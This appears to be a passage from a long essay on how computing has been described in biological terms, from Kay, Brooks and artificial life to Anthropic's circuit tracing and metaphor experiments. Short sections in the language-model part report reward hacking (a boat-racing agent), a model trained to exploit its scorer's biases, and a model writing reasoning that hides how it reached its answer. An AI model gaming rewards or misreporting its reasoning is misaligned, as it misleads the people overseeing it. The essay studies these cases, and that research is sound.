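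The "and/or" makes it hard to say how much the biology contributed, since a network of computers suggests the same design. Kay was also recalling events from more than 35 years earlier, and his short definition of the term in the same email mentions messages and hidden data but not cells. Holecek (2009), in *Erlang "object-oriented" after all?*, objected that cells all run at the same time without waiting for one another's replies, whereas Kay's objects do not work this way. This is a good objection to a strict analogy, but it matters less if the cells were only a picture that helped Kay think of a design, which he then had to judge on its merits.

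Fred Brooks, who had led development of a famously difficult operating system at IBM, used biology to argue for a way of working. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that software is more complex for its size than perhaps anything else people make, because no two parts are alike. Buildings and cars contain many repeated elements, but programmers combine any repeated code into a single shared piece.

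Brooks recalled the jolt he felt in 1958 when a friend talked of *building* a program, because until then he had thought of writing one. The building metaphor introduced useful ideas such as specifications, assembly and scaffolding. By 1986 he thought the metaphor had "outlived its usefulness", because programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance or to build without faults. He noted that the brain "is grown, not built", and concluded that people should grow software too.

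In practice this meant using a method the computer scientist Harlan Mills had proposed some years before. Programmers first make a system that runs but does nothing useful, with empty placeholders where its parts will go. Then they fill in the placeholders one at a time, so they always have a working program to test. Brooks reported, from his impressions of teaching a class rather than a controlled comparison, that teams of students could grow much more complex systems in four months than they could build. He also reported that their morale rose when the first picture appeared on the screen, even if it was only a rectangle.

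Under this method, a person still decides what each part is for and writes it. Brooks noted that the approach requires top-down design, and the same article argues that great designs come from great designers. "Grow" describes the order in which people do the work, and a mechanical description still fits the result.

### Artificial life

The artificial-life movement made a bolder claim. In September 1987 about 160 computer scientists, biologists and others met at Los Alamos to discuss simulated evolution, self-reproducing programs and computer models of flocking birds. The organiser, Christopher Langton, wrote in the field's founding paper, *Artificial Life*, that technology had brought people to the verge of creating "living" artefacts (the quotation marks are his).

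Langton wanted such artefacts so that biologists could compare life on Earth with other examples. All known life uses carbon chemistry and descends from common ancestors, so biologists cannot easily tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history on Earth. Since researchers seemed unlikely to find life elsewhere, they would have to make the other examples themselves. General-purpose computers made this seem possible because they can imitate any fully specified machine. So did cellular automata, grids of simple units that all follow the same local rules and can produce complicated patterns.

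Langton also drew on Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no general procedure can inspect a program and determine whether it will ever stop. Later work extended this result to other properties of a program's future behaviour. People therefore have to run some machines to find out what they will do. Although this doesn't make programs any more like organisms, it is a better argument for studying them empirically than the complaint that nobody understands them, because it applies even to a short program whose author chose every rule.

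### What users and children said

The people quoted so far were specialists making proposals. The sociologist Sherry Turkle recorded how other people talked about computers. Over six years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she interviewed more than 400 people, including engineers, hackers, AI researchers and children. Her book about them, *The Second Self*, came out in 1984. The first part of the 2005 edition is titled "The Animation of the Machine".

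*What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, a later essay by Turkle, explains why children of the early 1980s stopped describing machines in mechanical terms. They could understand a bicycle from its pedals and gears, but when they took the back off an electronic toy, they found a chip, a battery and some wires, which didn't show them how it worked. So they described the toys in psychological terms instead. One toy, Merlin, played noughts and crosses almost perfectly but was designed to slip now and then, so a trick that had beaten it once usually failed the next time. Robert, aged seven, called it a cheater and threw it into the sand. Jenny, aged six, objected that "knowing is part of cheating". The children were arguing about whether the toy had a mind, and some of them thought the answer settled whether it was alive.

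By the 1990s children were playing with simulated ecosystems and virtual pets, and their answers varied much more than before. Some told Turkle that the creatures in the game SimLife would be alive if they could travel. Another answer was that the creatures in Tierra, a program that simulates natural selection, were alive until someone switched the computer off. Laurence, fifteen, said that we get energy from the sun and the organisms in a computer get it from the plug in the wall, which is close to Haseltine's energy condition. An eleven-year-old disagreed because, although SimLife's creatures supposedly had mothers and fathers, she could see that it was "just numbers".

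The journalist Steven Levy had suggested placing artificial life on a continuum, with a simulated organism more alive than a car but less alive than a bacterium. Turkle found that children switched between several definitions of life, sometimes within one conversation, rather than ranking things this way. This is some evidence that people who say "sort of alive" may not have a scale in mind.

Adults also changed their vocabulary. In the early 1980s, computer users who called a machine "transparent" meant that they could open it and see how it worked. After Apple introduced the Macintosh, with its icons, they increasingly meant that they could use it without knowing how it worked. Turkle reports that adults remained more reluctant than children to call anything but biological organisms alive. In 1988, Dijkstra complained about talk of programs that "want" and "know" things, which suggests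 that programmers often talked that way at work.

Turkle's interviews are detailed, but she did not count how many people said each thing. The products also influenced the answers, because children used the words that came with the toys. SimLife described its creatures to players as organisms, and the makers of virtual pets asked children to feed the pets.

### Systems too complicated to manage

In the 2000s large companies brought biological language into the routine running of computers. In 2001 Paul Horn, the head of research at IBM, launched a programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Companies had connected so many machines and programs that they could not find enough skilled people to keep them running. Horn wanted systems that would configure, repair, tune and protect themselves,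 while people set the general policies. Like Brooks, he was recommending that engineers imitate an organism and was not claiming that computers had become organisms.

Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, an early parallel supercomputer, made the second kind of claim. According to *The Era of Entanglement* (2012), he said at a conference in October 2011 that people no longer understood the technology around them and now related to it much as they relate to a jungle. He called the new period the Entanglement. Arbesman took up the term in *Overcomplicated*, and a review from NPR Illinois (2016) predicted that a genuine artificial intelligence, if anyone ever built one, would be as messy and as shaped by history as people are, and that we wouldn't understand its workings.

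Hillis explained the idea more fully in a 2016 essay, *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, which Long Now republished. Much of it is sweeping, and the "jungle" includes corporations and governments as well as machines. The strongest part concerns programs produced by simulated evolution, in which a computer generates many variants, keeps the ones that perform best, alters them and repeats. On the Connection Machine, simulated walking creatures evolved to exploit a tiny rounding error in the hardware that the programmers had not known about. Hillis argues that it may make no sense to ask what a particular line in such a program is for. Engineers can assign a function to each part because they put the parts together with functions in mind, whereas an evolutionary process only keeps what works.

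This is a more serious challenge to mechanical description than anything in Kay or Brooks, because here the maker gave the parts no functions. But in 2016 very little commercial software was made this way. The jungle most engineers dealt with consisted of programs that people had written line by line.

### Language models as "grown, not built"

Talk of growth became much more common with language models. Some years earlier, a blurb from the investment firm a16z for a podcast about Arbesman's book had already described ordinary computing systems as "almost grown". The argument about language models, which is closer to Hillis's, is that engineers design the training process but nobody assigns a function to any of the numbers it produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called a chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted".

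Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the best-known version in a speech in Berkeley, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He says that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". In his account, developers set up the right initial conditions, put a scaffold in the ground, and get something more complex than they could have designed. (For Brooks, scaffolding had belonged to the language of building.) Clark compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But with AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

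Clark gives several reasons:

- Capabilities have repeatedly appeared as developers used more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle to more of the same.
- Tests of Anthropic's newest model showed a jump in "situational awareness": it sometimes acted as though it knew that it was a tool.
- Systems pursue the goals that training rewards instead of the ones that people intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire to collect points, without ever finishing the race.
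- AI already helps to write the code for its successors.

These reasons support the claim that AI is "not predictable" much better than the claim that it is a "creature". The racing program was far simpler than a language model, and its behaviour makes sense once one knows how the game awarded points. Clark also says that whether AI is really self-aware is "not load-bearing" for his argument, because a system that is too complex to explain or predict is frightening either way. Without self-awareness, though, "creature" adds little to the claim that developers cannot fully predict what they make. Clark had made that point six months earlier with a machine as his example, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He imagined Ford admitting that it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and calling this a long-term research challenge.

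Another comparison from Anthropic is narrower and easier to assess. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues along with a method for tracing some of the steps inside a model, compares training with evolution because both are fairly simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms researchers have to discover afterwards. The model's makers therefore lack a blueprint of their own machine, which puts them in the position McCulloch was in when he envied von Neumann's blueprint. The comparison implies nothing about whether a model is alive or has a mind.

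Writers have since tried other biological comparisons. Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, compares the arrival of AI with the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. AI corresponds to the nucleus, and humans to the mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that supply the cell with energy. This comparison makes AI part of a larger system that includes people, so it is hard to combine with Clark's creature in a dark room. Rao complains that the usual idea of AI, as a very powerful computer or a synthetic mind, comes from mid-twentieth-century science fiction and research and is older than the technology it is supposed to explain. The same complaint seems to apply to Clark's creature.

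### Replies to Clark

Some readers thought Clark had not gone too far. Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* called it a fact that these systems are becoming self-aware, even if they are not sentient. That is more than the evidence shows. A model that often mentions that it is being tested has some information about its situation and uses it, but whether this counts as self-awareness depends on how the term is defined.

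The technology site The Stack was unimpressed, and quoted the computer scientist Elena Simperl, who said that AI has no consciousness, emotions or intentions and that treating it as human leads to misplaced trust and bad decisions. She called it "very impressive software that processes data and follows programmed instructions". Her warning about trust is reasonable, particularly for products sold as companions. But Clark had said that his argument did not depend on consciousness, and "follows programmed instructions" leaves out his main point. The programmed instructions in a language model mostly specify how to multiply and add numbers, and none of them specify how to answer a question about tax law.

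Other critics looked at who benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to the essay by accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people into rules that would suit Anthropic. A company also has a simpler commercial motive to call its product mysterious and immensely powerful, because doing so advertises it. Clark mentions in the same speech that leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on the prediction that their systems would keep improving. He in turn accuses unnamed people of spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is "just a machine". Both sides' interests are a reason to check their claims, but a company can profit from a true description. Clark also urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems,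 which counts slightly in his favour.

Two groups of academics proposed different descriptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected it to change society greatly, but over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also argued that people can keep control of it. This contradicts Clark's forecasts more than his account of how developers make AI. Farmers grow hybrid maize, and nobody chose the function of each of its genes, but it is still a normal technology.

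The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and libraries. Such technologies let people use information that many others have produced. On this view, asking what a language model wants is as mistaken as asking what a library wants. This explains well why models contain so much information about human affairs. It is less convincing for language-model agents, which do things no library does, such as running a program, detecting that it failed and trying again. Rao starts from almost the same facts, stressing that models formed out of the books, jokes and arguments that people put online, but he arrives at a biological description. The source of a model's information therefore does not decide between the two descriptions.

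### One shift or several revivals

Technologists have turned to biology repeatedly since the 1940s, rather than gradually shifting from seeing computers as machines to seeing them as organisms. Von Neumann was comparing instructions with genes in 1948, when hardly any computers existed. *Hitchhiker's Guide to Biomorphic Software*, a survey by the NASA engineer Kenneth Lodding, shows how often interest returned. Turing wrote about networks resembling neurons in 1948, and his manager called the paper a schoolboy essay. Artificial neural networks attracted attention around 1962, lost it after critics showed their limits, and regained it in 1982. A pioneering book on programs that imitate evolution appeared in 1975, followed by software modeled on flocking birds in 1986 and on ants in 1992. Each time, researchers with a new problem or technique went back to biology for ideas.

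Technologists' vocabulary does not divide neatly into biological and mechanical terms. *An Examination of Some Metaphorical Contexts for Biologically Motivated Computing* (Paton, Nwana and colleagues, 1994) associated growth, adaptability, individuality, and life and death with the "organism" metaphor, but listed "goal" under "machine", alongside control and efficiency. Engineers' talk of goals in that period is therefore not evidence of a turn towards biology.

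The best measurement of a trend covers descriptions of technology as human, which are related to biological and mechanical descriptions but different from them. Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced AnthroScore in 2024 to measure how far a text treats something as human. To score a sentence about a model, for example, they hide the words "the model" and have a language model estimate which pronoun belongs in the gap. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of a human pronoun, such as "she", divided by that of a non-human one, such as "it". "The model struggles with long questions" should score higher than "the model has twelve layers". They found that the average score rose steadily across 15 years of research papers. Papers about language models scored highest, and news headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

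AnthroScore shows a fairly steady rise in human-like wording since the late 2000s. This is better evidence of a trend than a collection of famous quotations, which historians select because they are striking. The rise could reflect a change of subject as much as a change of attitude, because more papers now concern systems that answer questions, which are hard to describe without verbs that usually go with people. AnthroScore can also miss biological comparisons, since a paper that compared a neural network to a fungus might well get a low score because people call a fungus "it". The longer record of biological comparisons looks like a series of revivals.

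The purpose of comparing computing systems to organisms seems to have changed across the revivals. Kay, Brooks and IBM offered organisms as a model for what engineers should make, while Hillis and Clark said that engineers had already made something like an organism, or at least something that people have to approach like one. Neural networks give a good technical reason for this change, because training produces mechanisms nobody designed. That reason doesn't apply to a bank's old accounts program, so anyone who defends describing it in this way has to rely on Arbesman's argument from complexity.

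A description's popularity is poor evidence that it is accurate. Langton observed that people have always explained nature through the leading technology of their time, from pneumatics in ancient Greece to clockwork and then computation. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that reportedly ate, quacked and digested its food, and had more than 400 moving pieces in a single wing. Clockwork was the most advanced technology available, so it was natural to think that animals worked similarly. It took experiments on animals to show that real ducks work differently.

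## Biological ideas and methods tried on computing systems

Some researchers have applied biological ideas to computers and measured the results. Engineers have copied mechanisms from organisms into software. Scientists have compared finished software with organisms or studied computing systems with biologists' methods.

### An immune system for files

An immune system has to attack microbes it has never encountered without attacking the body's own cells. It does this partly with T cells, white blood cells whose receptors bind to particular fragments of protein. The body makes these receptors by an almost random genetic process, so some of them bind to its own proteins. T cells with such receptors die in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, before they can do any harm. Immunologists call this negative selection. The surviving cells can recognise foreign proteins even though the body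 never had a list of them.

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a method for detecting when a virus has altered a file. The computer scientist Anil Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Many virus detectors of the time searched for patterns from known viruses, so they could miss new ones. This method required only information about the uninfected file.

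Forrest and colleagues illustrate it with a file of sixteen binary digits:

1. The program cuts the file into four strings: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. These are "self".
2. It generates random strings of the same length and compares each with self. Two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The random string 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, so the program throws it away. It also throws away 1100, which agrees with 0000 in the last two.
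3. The random string 1101 doesn't match any of the four, so the program keeps it as a detector.
4. From then on, the program regularly compares the file with its detectors. Suppose a virus changes 0000 to 0100. The new string agrees with 1101 in the second and third positions, and the program raises an alarm.

If the virus had changed 0000 to 0010 instead, no permitted detector could have caught it, because every string that matches 0010 also matches one of the original four. Forrest and colleagues recognised that, more generally, a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program would be undetectable. They suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer, so that the same virus would be unlikely to escape detection on all of them.

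Their main experiment used 32-digit strings, and two strings matched if they agreed in eight neighbouring positions. Two random strings match with probability *p* = 0.0502. If a random string replaces one of the protected strings, the chance that all *n* detectors miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 46 detectors this is about 0.094, so they should catch roughly 91 percent of such changes. The formula does not depend on the size of the file, so 46 detectors should protect a large file as well as a small one.

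Making the detectors is the difficult part. A random string survives only if it matches none of the *s* protected strings, which has a probability of about (1 − *p*)ˢ, where *p* is the chance of matching any one of them. To protect eight strings, the program had to generate 69 random strings on average to get its 46 detectors. To protect 128 strings, which is only 512 bytes of data, it had to generate 34,915. Those detectors caught 84.3 percent of the random changes, somewhat fewer than the formula predicts. Forrest and colleagues saw one advantage in this difficulty, because an attacker who altered a file would also find it hard to make new detectors that hid the alteration.

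The method did better against a real virus called Timid, which adds 300 bytes to a file and so creates many foreign strings at once. Ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. Small changes were harder to detect, and 100 detectors caught a one-character change to another program only 76 percent of the time. The researchers therefore borrowed a second idea from immunology, that each individual has a different set of protective cells. If five computers each made their own 100 detectors, the chance that all five would miss the change was less than one in a thousand.

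The method does not detect deletions, assumes that the file was clean at the start, and suits only files that seldom change. On a single computer, a conventional checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file) detects almost any change with far less computation. Researchers who later tried negative selection on network traffic also found that generating enough detectors took too long. The idea inspired much further research but was only a partial success as engineering.

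### Useful borrowings and accurate descriptions

A US National Research Council committee reviewed the use of biological ideas in computing in *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005). It found only a few successful examples and wrote that "the jury is still out" on biology's value for computing. The committee expected biology to help in the short term mainly with specific problems that computer scientists understood poorly.

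The committee gave several reasons for caution. An organism has to move, feed, defend itself and reproduce, so its design is a compromise, and an engineer who wants only one of these functions has to work out which parts to leave out. Evolution also leaves behind remnants of earlier solutions. And it often solves the same problem in more than one way: fish and squid propel themselves differently, and an engineer can't tell just by looking which is the better one to copy. The committee thought that organisms were most useful as proof that something is possible. Birds showed that flight was possible, but in its view studying birds did not lead to the airplane. (This is a little hard on the Wright brothers, who watched how soaring birds twisted their wingtips to keep their balance.)

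Artificial neural networks, one of the committee's examples, have been far more successful than it suggested and are now the basis of almost all advanced AI, including language models. They succeeded without becoming much more like brains. Engineers usually train them by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error, and most neuroscientists doubt that brains learn in quite this way. The committee also mentioned attention, the brain's way of concentrating on part of what the senses deliver, as something machines might copy. "Attention" is now the name of a central component of language models, but this component computes a weighted average, and the engineers who introduced it were trying to improve machine translation.

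Simulated evolution has had successes too. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then. But the models have learned from enormous amounts of human code, so the changes they propose are very unlike random mutations.

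These borrowings do not show that computers are like organisms, because a borrowed procedure can solve an engineer's problem whether or not the biological description fits the system. Negative selection works because of the probabilities above, which would be the same if T cells did not exist, so a statistician who knew no immunology could have invented it. The committee listed immune-based computer security among the valuable ideas that came from inaccurate models of biology. If a wrong account of the immune system can lead to a useful program, the program's usefulness is very weak evidence that the account is right, and even weaker evidence that a computer resembles a body.

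A resemblance that engineers built in deliberately is also weak evidence about other computers. Forrest and colleagues' program resembles a thymus in one respect because they designed it to. Supporting a biological description of computing systems in general would require finding similarities that nobody intended.

### A bacterium and an operating system

Koon-Kiu Yan, Mark Gerstein and colleagues at Yale looked for such similarities in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010). People often call the genome an organism's operating system, and Gerstein said the group wanted to test that analogy. They compared the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with Linux, a widely used operating system that its programmers did not model on bacteria.

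The bacterium *E. coli* and the Linux operating system can both be drawn as networks of control. In a cell, some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off. In Linux, programmers write functions that each do a particular job, and many functions call others. A map of these calls is a call graph. *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) reports 12,391 functions in Linux and 1,378 known interactions among the bacterium's genes. Researchers sorted the genes and functions into three levels: master regulators, which control others but are not controlled themselves; middle managers, which control others and are also controlled; and workhorses, which control nothing.

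Both networks turned out to be hierarchies, but of opposite shapes:

| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parts in the upper two levels | under 5% | over 80% |
| Share of modules that overlap | 5% | about 80% |
| Where the oldest parts are | mostly workhorses | often in the upper levels |
| What has happened to old parts | little change | heavy rewriting |

A module here is a master regulator together with everything below it. In the bacterium, a rise in temperature may activate one master gene, which switches on genes that few other master genes use. In Linux, many high-level functions rely on the same few workhorses.

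The researchers attribute the difference to how the two systems came about. Programmers save time by reusing functions that already work. This makes the system fragile, because even a simple update to a shared function can disrupt everything that relies on it. But programmers can foresee some of the damage and repair the rest. Gerstein says in *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010) that engineers concentrate on the heavily used parts, as they would with busy city streets. A bacterium has nobody to adjust the dependent parts when a mutation changes a shared one, so such a mutation is likely to be fatal. Over billions of years, selection has therefore favoured specialised parts that can fail independently.

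This explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to only two networks, after seeing how they differed. If it is right, other evolved networks should look like the bacterium's. Zimmer points out that the human gene network may not, because a typical human gene has many switches, and a full map might show a top-heavy network with a lot of overlap, as in Linux. In that case, evolution alone would not explain why the bacterium's network is tidy.

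The result also depends on which networks one compares. Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, looked at how common each gene is across about 500 bacterial species and how common each software package is across more than two million Linux computers. The two patterns were almost the same. Most components are rare, and for each tenfold increase in frequency, the number of components at that frequency falls roughly thirtyfold. A small group of components is found in nearly every bacterium or computer.

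Pang and Maslov reproduce this pattern with a simple model. It starts with a few components and adds new ones one at a time, each depending on about two existing components chosen at random. Any system that includes a component must also include everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, so components that many others depend on become common. The model predicts that about √*N* of *N* connected components will be nearly universal, or about 100 out of 10,000. It works equally well whether natural selection or a programmer adds the components. The similarity is real and unintended, but it follows from the way both systems build new parts on top of old ones, so it is no reason to think that Linux is alive or that bacteria are software.

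*Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* also reports similarities between networks of software packages and gene regulation networks. Both have relatively few links, short paths between components, and high modularity. This finding and the Yale result can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a package is a much larger unit than a function, and a system can have distinct packages that contain many shared functions.

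The Yale comparison fits poorly with Arbesman's argument that software resembles biology because its parts have become so interconnected. Linux was far more interconnected than the bacterium, because programmers habitually reused functions.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The method Arbesman recommended might not work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' techniques on a computing system that engineers already understood completely, to find out whether the techniques would reveal how it works. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and called it a "model organism", in the sense that Coutanche wants to reserve for living things. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations.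 From this map they had written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, perhaps by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. It stores the result and reads the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of smaller circuits that add single digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to anything like this description.

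The researchers first imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. No transistor on the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*, though a careless researcher might conclude from these results that some are. The 385 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that some games used while starting up and others didn't.

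Next they measured each transistor's "tuning", as neuroscientists do when they look for cells that respond to a certain kind of image. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples they show has a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like a brain's. In the chip, these rhythms are side effects of the computation and reveal little about it.

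Some methods did find real features. One statistical technique estimates how regions of the chip influence each other. It correctly showed that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is using, affect the accumulator, where it collects results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another technique, which condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few underlying patterns, picked out the processor's clock and the signal that controls whether it reads or writes memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the processor reads, decodes and executes instructions in a cycle. More data would not have helped much, because the simulation already recorded the state of every transistor and wire.

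Jonas and Kording mention several limits of their study. They observed the processor only while it was starting games, and they suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They used standard techniques in a deliberately naive way. A brain also differs from a processor in many respects, so a method that fails on the chip could still work on neurons. But they see no particular reason to expect this, and they argue that neuroscientists should first test their methods on systems whose workings are already known.

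### Tracing circuits in a language model

Nobody has a textbook description of a language model to check findings against. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produces particular answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Like Jonas and Kording, they could record and change anything inside the system.

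The model's basic units are artificial neurons, which are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Earlier researchers often changed the activity of one component at a time to see what happened to the output, which is a gentler relative of disabling transistors. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains in a short history of these methods, such experiments become impractical as the number of components grows. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the alternative that Anthropic's researchers used:

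1. They train a second network to imitate the neurons' combined output with a different set of units, called features. For Haiku there are 30 million features, but the training allows only a few of them to be active at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.
2. They label a feature by looking at passages of text that activate it. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.
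3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A contribution is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. If a Texas feature had an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2.
4. They draw the contributions as arrows between features, remove the weak ones and group similar features together. The result is an attribution graph. Removing the weak parts typically leaves about a tenth of the features, at the cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
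5. They go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress the features in the graph, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Step 5 is necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer by a different route. The imitation is also imperfect, and for a smaller test model it produced the same next word or word fragment as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add corrections for each prompt to make the outputs agree, but they can't interpret the corrections. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

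Their introductory example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model appears to use two routes at once, rather than only a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital, and together these lead to "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

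When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Finally, they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

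Biologists use the term "feedforward loop" for a direct connection that runs alongside an indirect one, and Lindsey and colleagues note that these loops are common in living cells. The feedforward loop is a rare case of a specific biological concept that applies neatly to a language model. But Pang and Maslov found many of the same loops among Linux packages, so they may be more a feature of networks in general than of living things.

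Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The published examples are successes, selected because they were interesting. The researchers also warn that if they searched a model for dangerous mechanisms and found none, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

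Several papers from 2026 extend the method. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds the graphs strikingly descriptive, but reports that labelling and grouping their features takes a lot of labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the labelling, which should allow researchers to trace many more prompts and so replace a few chosen successes with something closer to a survey. Even good labels won't help with the parts that the imitation fails to capture.

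*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to check whether the reasoning a language model writes out before answering matches how it reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. The 2026 method traces the circuits behind selected steps of the written reasoning and looks for mismatches between the circuits and the text. Because the traced graph only approximates the model's computation, some mismatches may be errors in the graph, and anyone using the method has to find out how many.

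### Probing with and without a blueprint

Both research groups had a complete wiring diagram, and neither found it enough. Jonas and Kording could see that their methods were failing because they also had the designers' account of what the parts are for. Without that account, they might have spent years studying transistors as if they were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Anthropic's researchers have no such protection. They label a feature by what activates it. A transistor's tuning is measured the same way, and tuning was misleading on the chip. "Satisfying insight" is their own judgement, and people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

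The California experiment is much better evidence than the labels, and the chip study included nothing like it. Disabling a transistor shows only that a game needs it. Swapping the features made the model give the specific new answer predicted from the graph, out of all the words it could have given. To match this, Jonas and Kording would have had to copy some transistors' activity from one game into another and correctly predict what appeared on the screen. Their results are therefore strong evidence against recording everything and searching for patterns, but much weaker evidence against forming a specific hypothesis and intervening to test it. They say that the right hypothesis about a brain's structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it. Attribution graphs are useful mainly because they help researchers think of such hypotheses.

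Interventions also have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their technique guarantees some of the predicted changes inside the model, so they rely mainly on changes in what the model writes. A successful swap shows that the Texas step matters, but not that the graph includes everything else that matters.

In one case the researchers knew part of the answer in advance. They studied a version of Haiku that had been deliberately trained to have a fault, so that it catered to known biases in the program that scored its answers. One was a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph contained features for the scoring program's biases, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But most of the push towards chocolate came through other routes, which seemed to be a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate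 whenever the subject was food, so knowing what the trainers had rewarded was not enough to predict the resulting mechanism.

This supports the claim that developers of language models, like biologists, have to discover mechanisms that nobody designed, but it does not make those mechanisms biological. The Dallas graph shows parts, how they are connected and what each one does, much as an engineer's diagram of a processor would. It is not a mechanical description only because no maker gave the parts those functions. When circuit tracing succeeds, biologists' methods produce an account that looks more like engineering than biology. Lindsey and colleagues compare features with cells, but add that the analogy "shouldn't be taken too literally", because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

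Jonas and Kording's advice to neuroscientists, to test their methods on a system that is already understood, would suit this field as well. Someone could build a small network by hand to carry out a known procedure, give it to researchers who had not seen the design, and count how many of the procedure's steps appeared in their graphs and how many steps in the graphs were not part of the procedure.

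## Surveys and experiments on the effects of metaphors

Dijkstra thought the word "bug" hid the programmer's responsibility, and Simperl warned that people who treat AI as human will trust it too much. Both assumed the words people hear about a system change what they believe about it or how they use it. Researchers can test this by describing the same thing differently to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

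### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics, and a later verb matched the metaphor. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others mainly proposed finding the causes of crime or making social reforms. Only 3 percent of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the paragraph that influenced them most.

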